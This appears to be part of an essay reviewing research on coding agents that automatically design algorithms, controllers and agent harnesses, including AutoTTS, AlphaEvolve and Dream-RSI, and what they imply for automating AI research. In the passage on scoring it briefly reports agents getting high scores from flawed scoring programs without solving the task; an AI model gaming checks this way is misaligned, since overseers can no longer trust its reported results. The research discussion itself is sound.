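The agent's clearest contribution is the smoothed trend signal, which neither the prompt nor the earlier methods contain. The smoothing is an exponential moving average, a standard way to steady a noisy measurement. It has a modest effect in CMC, mainly adding a short delay before stopping.

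There is still a good case that the agent did something valuable. Claude Code combined gradual branching with early stopping, which none of the human-designed methods in the comparison did, and chose 24 constants that let a single number, β, control the program. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 improved accuracy in all eight held-out pairings of model and benchmark, which suggests the schedule works as intended, at least between those two values. The search took only 160 minutes. A researcher could probably have thought of each rule, but would have needed time to write five controllers, read their traces and adjust the settings.

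But this doesn't show that people would have struggled to design the program. Researchers rarely rely on intuition alone, and people have since published controllers with similarly intricate rules, such as MARS and ParaTempo. A fair test would be to give several researchers the same prompt, data and amount of time. Rerunning the agent without the hints about early consensus, pruning and depth would also help. If it still wrote a similar program, it would deserve more of the credit.

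### Earlier program searches

AutoTTS belongs to a line of work in which a language model writes programs and an automatic test scores them. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2024. FunSearch searched for programs that build mathematical objects, scored the objects, and found new constructions in extremal combinatorics, which studies how large a collection can be without containing some pattern.

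AlphaEvolve extended the approach in 2025. It scored programs by how well they solved more than fifty open mathematical problems, and it improved the best known result on about a fifth of the problems. People designed the search itself, including the rule for choosing which earlier programs to show the model. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* attributes AlphaEvolve's success partly to that design, not only to the strength of Google's Gemini models.

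Other searches improve AI systems instead of solving mathematical problems. ADAS, from 2024, searched for whole agent architectures, scored them on benchmark tasks, and found some that outperformed hand-designed agents. Meta-Harness, from March 2026, searched for better harnesses, where a harness is the program around a model that determines what information is stored, retrieved and shown to the model. Meta-Harness's coding agent read the code, scores and traces of every earlier version, and AutoTTS gives its agent feedback in the same form. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 4.8 on 89 command-line tasks. The resulting harness scored 79%, compared with 72% for the harness that Dream-RSI's own search started from.

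*Learning to Discover at Test Time* introduced TTT-Discover, which also trains the model while it works on a problem. It used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and cost a few hundred dollars per problem. It set records on two mathematical problems, past programming contests, and a biology task, and wrote GPU code that ran up to twice as fast as earlier code.

TTT-Discover seeks one excellent solution to one problem, while AutoTTS needs a program that works well on new questions, which makes its success harder to verify. If a program finds a better way to pack circles into a square, anyone can check the packing, no matter how many attempts failed first. A controller's score on 30 problems is only an estimate of how it will do on others, and repeated searching can make that estimate too optimistic.

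### A coding agent without a designed search

The AutoTTS agent had instructions to work in rounds, read past results and propose something new. In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this structure an agent needs. They gave Claude Code a problem description, a simple starting solution and a scoring script, then let it run.

| Problem | Claude Code | Best published result | Running time |
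|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63598844 | 2.63598308 | 16.6 hours |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38086945 | 0.38087532 | 30.8 hours |
| An autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5028628969 | 1.5028628983 | 40.4 hours |

All three results were records, though the last improved on the old one only in the ninth decimal place. People also helped by encouraging the agent to continue. On circle packing, it was ready to stop at 2.50 until the researchers told it that the record was 2.6359 and that they believed it could do better. It then tried different methods, found a useful one in an online discussion and reached 2.619, before improving further on its own. On the Erdős problem, it stopped after beating the record, and another one-sentence prompt led it to increase its margin about sevenfold.

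The agent also wasted effort. On the autocorrelation problem, it ran the same unsuccessful optimisation method more than 15 times because it lost track of earlier results. On the Erdős problem, it left nearly 60% of the notifications from its 174 background tasks unread. The saved history in AutoTTS helps the agent avoid some of this waste.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave a coding agent a better memory. The agent plans its own search, stores every attempt in a database, and periodically hands over to a fresh agent with the same database. Its programs would have placed first against the human competitors in seven past programming contests. They also cite a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline. These results suggest that people may soon have little to add to the search procedure, but in all of these experiments people still supplied the problem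 and the scoring method.

### New ideas or better settings

An agent may get a higher score just by finding better settings, without finding a better algorithm. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied 121 program searches on 16 tasks. Changing numerical settings was the most common type of edit, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

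They then took programs from partway through the mathematical searches and tuned only their settings, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full search. On these tasks, ordinary tuning could have replaced most of the later search.

The same test would take little compute for AutoTTS because the branches are already stored. Someone could tune the controller from Claude Code's second round, which already gave agreeing branches extra steps and opened branches when confidence stalled. If the tuned controller matched CMC on new problems, the smoothed trend signal would have contributed little.

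Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* that agents' results also depend on whether they start from an existing program. They tested four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on scheduling, routing and industrial planning problems. The agents often improved existing programs, and in several areas the gains carried over to new cases. When they started from nothing, they beat the human-designed methods on a relatively simple scheduling problem but fell far behind expert programs on harder problems.

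Even when the agents started from an expert program, their improvement was sometimes easy to match. For example, they improved EAX, a leading program for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), but a simple change to one of EAX's settings did at least as well.

Claude Code started with working versions of ASC, ESC and Parallel-Probe, so AutoTTS is closer to improving existing programs than to starting from nothing. These methods are also short sets of rules, so Claude Code's success doesn't show that it could design a competitive method in a field with mature, complicated software.

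### Controllers for physical systems

Coding agents can also write controllers for simulated machines. A controller turns sensor measurements into actions such as motor commands. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave three Claude models one hour per session to write controllers as programs without neural networks. It compared these programs with neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller through trial and error.

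On three walking and hopping robots, the agents had to match the trained controller's speed and reach at least 90% of its score. They succeeded in one of nine sessions with the hopper and three of nine each with the walker and the humanoid. All three successful humanoid programs were textbook designs with adjusted settings, so the agents had done useful engineering but had not come up with a new idea.

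The successful humanoid programs all failed when the motors became weaker, a condition that the task hadn't included. When the researchers required both speed and robustness, two of nine sessions produced a humanoid program that passed every test, while reinforcement learning with varied training conditions failed the task. But all nine agent sessions failed a test with strong pushes, which a neural-network controller passed after training on a wider range of disturbances.

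*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) reports stronger results on simulated fluids. The agents wrote programs that matched or beat the best reinforcement-learning controller in 10 of 13 environments, with the same number of simulations. The programs were short enough for an engineer to read, and some used recognisable physical mechanisms.

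The humanoid results are a warning for AutoTTS because an agent has little reason to provide a quality that its instructions and score leave out. The search that produced CMC didn't account for waiting time or memory use.

### Dream-RSI: improving the search itself

In AutoTTS, the agent improved how a model allocates computation to a question, but people decided how the agent would search. In Dream-RSI, published in September 2026, an agent also improves the search strategy. Five of its 17 authors, including Tong Zheng, had worked on AutoTTS.

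In this system, a coding agent tries to solve a research problem, such as making a program run faster. Each attempt either starts from the original files or continues from an earlier attempt, so the attempts form a tree. An *exploration policy* decides which attempts to continue, when to start over, how many to run at once and when to stop. These decisions are much like a controller's, except that each step is a whole attempt by a coding agent instead of 500 tokens of reasoning.

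Dream-RSI then alternates between live work and replay:

1. The coding agent works on the problem under the current policy, and the system records every attempt and its score.
2. Another agent rewrites the policy three times, testing each version on the recorded trees.
3. The version with the best replay score, or the current policy if none beats it, guides the next round of live work.

In replay, a policy gets credit for reaching a high score with few attempts and for running attempts in parallel. As in AutoTTS, one number from 0 to 1 controls how freely the policy uses compute. Reading a recorded attempt takes almost no compute, whereas testing a policy live could require dozens or hundreds of new attempts.

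Zheng, Wu and colleagues compared this with a search that kept its original policy throughout. The table covers eight of their nine tasks, with two models for the last one.

| Task | Dream-RSI compared with the fixed policy |
|---|---|
| Two graphics-processor programs (VGG16, LayerNorm) | Similar speed after 59% and 44% fewer attempts |
| Two others (ConvDiv, ConvMax) | 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast after a similar number of attempts |
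| Sum-difference problem (higher is better) | Better: 1.14543 against 1.14405 |
| Autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Slightly worse: 1.45638 against 1.45600 |
| Circle packing | The same: 2.635983 |
| Lasso, a statistical method, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average time 2,931 ms against 3,587 ms, after 42% fewer attempts |
| Lasso with Gemini 3.7 Flash | Average time 2,351 ms against 2,517 ms, after 41% fewer attempts |

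The Lasso result with Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker than its average suggests. Dream-RSI's program was faster on only one of the six test datasets, but that dataset took so long that it dominated the average. By the geometric mean, which weights all six equally, the program was about 13% slower than the one from the fixed policy. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was about 8% faster by the same measure. Saving about 40% of the attempts is still useful, but the better policy didn't always lead to a better program.

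The ninth task was to improve a harness, and the score on the 89 command-line tasks rose from 72% to 81%. With two runs per task, this is 15 more successes out of 178. The lead over the rerun of Meta-Harness was only three or four successes. The search used the same tasks to compare harnesses, so the final score may be too high. Zheng, Wu and colleagues didn't run a fixed-policy comparison here because they estimated that another search would cost over $100,000.

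Replay is also less reliable here than in AutoTTS. A recorded tree contains only the attempts that an earlier policy chose to make, so replay can identify a policy that reaches a known result with less work, but only live runs can show whether that policy would find a better result. The coding agent is also prompted to read earlier proposals before making its own. If these include attempts from other parts of the same tree, a different policy would have changed what the agent read and therefore what it wrote. AutoTTS doesn't have this problem because its branches never share text.

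The "RSI" in Dream-RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improvements to make further ones. Dream-RSI does this in a narrow sense, since only the policy's code changes while the models and the scoring stay the same. People also wrote much of the strategy into the prompt. For example, each batch of attempts must balance refining strong attempts with exploring new ones, and may include at most one repair of a failed attempt. So, as with CMC, it is unclear how much of the final policy came from the agent.

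### What the successful searches have in common

Most of these searches had a score that a program could calculate with little compute, a small program to edit, and feedback within minutes. Circle packing has all three, and checking a packing takes a fraction of a second. Testing a controller for question answering didn't give quick feedback with little compute until Zheng and colleagues stored the branches in advance. This human contribution may have been the most important one in the project.

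A score that takes little compute also has to measure the right thing. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to correct several scoring programs from earlier work because an agent could get a high score without solving the task. In the circle-packing experiment by Liu, Yang and colleagues, the agent found that its score had risen only because of rounding tolerances in the solver, and fixed the problem itself, but relying on agents to always do this would be risky.

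Much research doesn't meet these conditions. Nobody can automatically score whether a question is worth asking, and experiments that take weeks allow little trial and error. Success on problems that meet the conditions is therefore weak evidence of how agents would do on other research.

### What this says about automating AI research

AutoTTS is a small example of AI contributing to AI research. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Claude improved the way other, much smaller models use their computation. It didn't improve itself, so it was no better at running the next search.

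Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Such a percentage depends on how one divides the work. In AutoTTS, for example, Claude Code clearly led the writing of a controller within a project that people led.

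One sceptical argument is that choosing problems and building reliable scores will remain the bottleneck. If the 26% of work led by Claude took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from the remaining 74%, which may include the parts that are hardest to automate.

Agents are starting to take on some of those parts too. *RSI-Forge* (2026) describes a system in which one agent turns a published paper into a research task, with a starting solution and a scoring program. Another agent independently reproduces the paper's method to check that the task works. The agents' work is close to what people did in AutoTTS, although the research questions still come from existing papers. In PersonTTS, Wang, Liu and colleagues had an agent write the advice that guided later searches.

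Longer projects may be a separate obstacle. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) let four coding agents work on 14 open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. They compared the agents' progress with the simple alternative of making many independent attempts and keeping the best.

The gains from that alternative are predictable. If one group makes ten times as many attempts as another, the larger group will have the best attempt 10 times out of 11. The agents initially improved faster than this because they could build on their own work, but as sessions grew longer, their progress slowed and eventually fell below that rate. In one programming contest, the best human competitors kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

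Stronger models have appeared since then, and the slowdown may come later for them. In one experiment, three medium-length sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones with the same total number of tokens. AutoTTS took five rounds of about half an hour each, which required relatively little continued learning from the agent. Its speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast an agent would complete a project that takes people months.

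Zheng and colleagues also don't report how long they spent building the environment, writing the prompt and running preliminary experiments, so readers can't calculate how much research time the agent saved.
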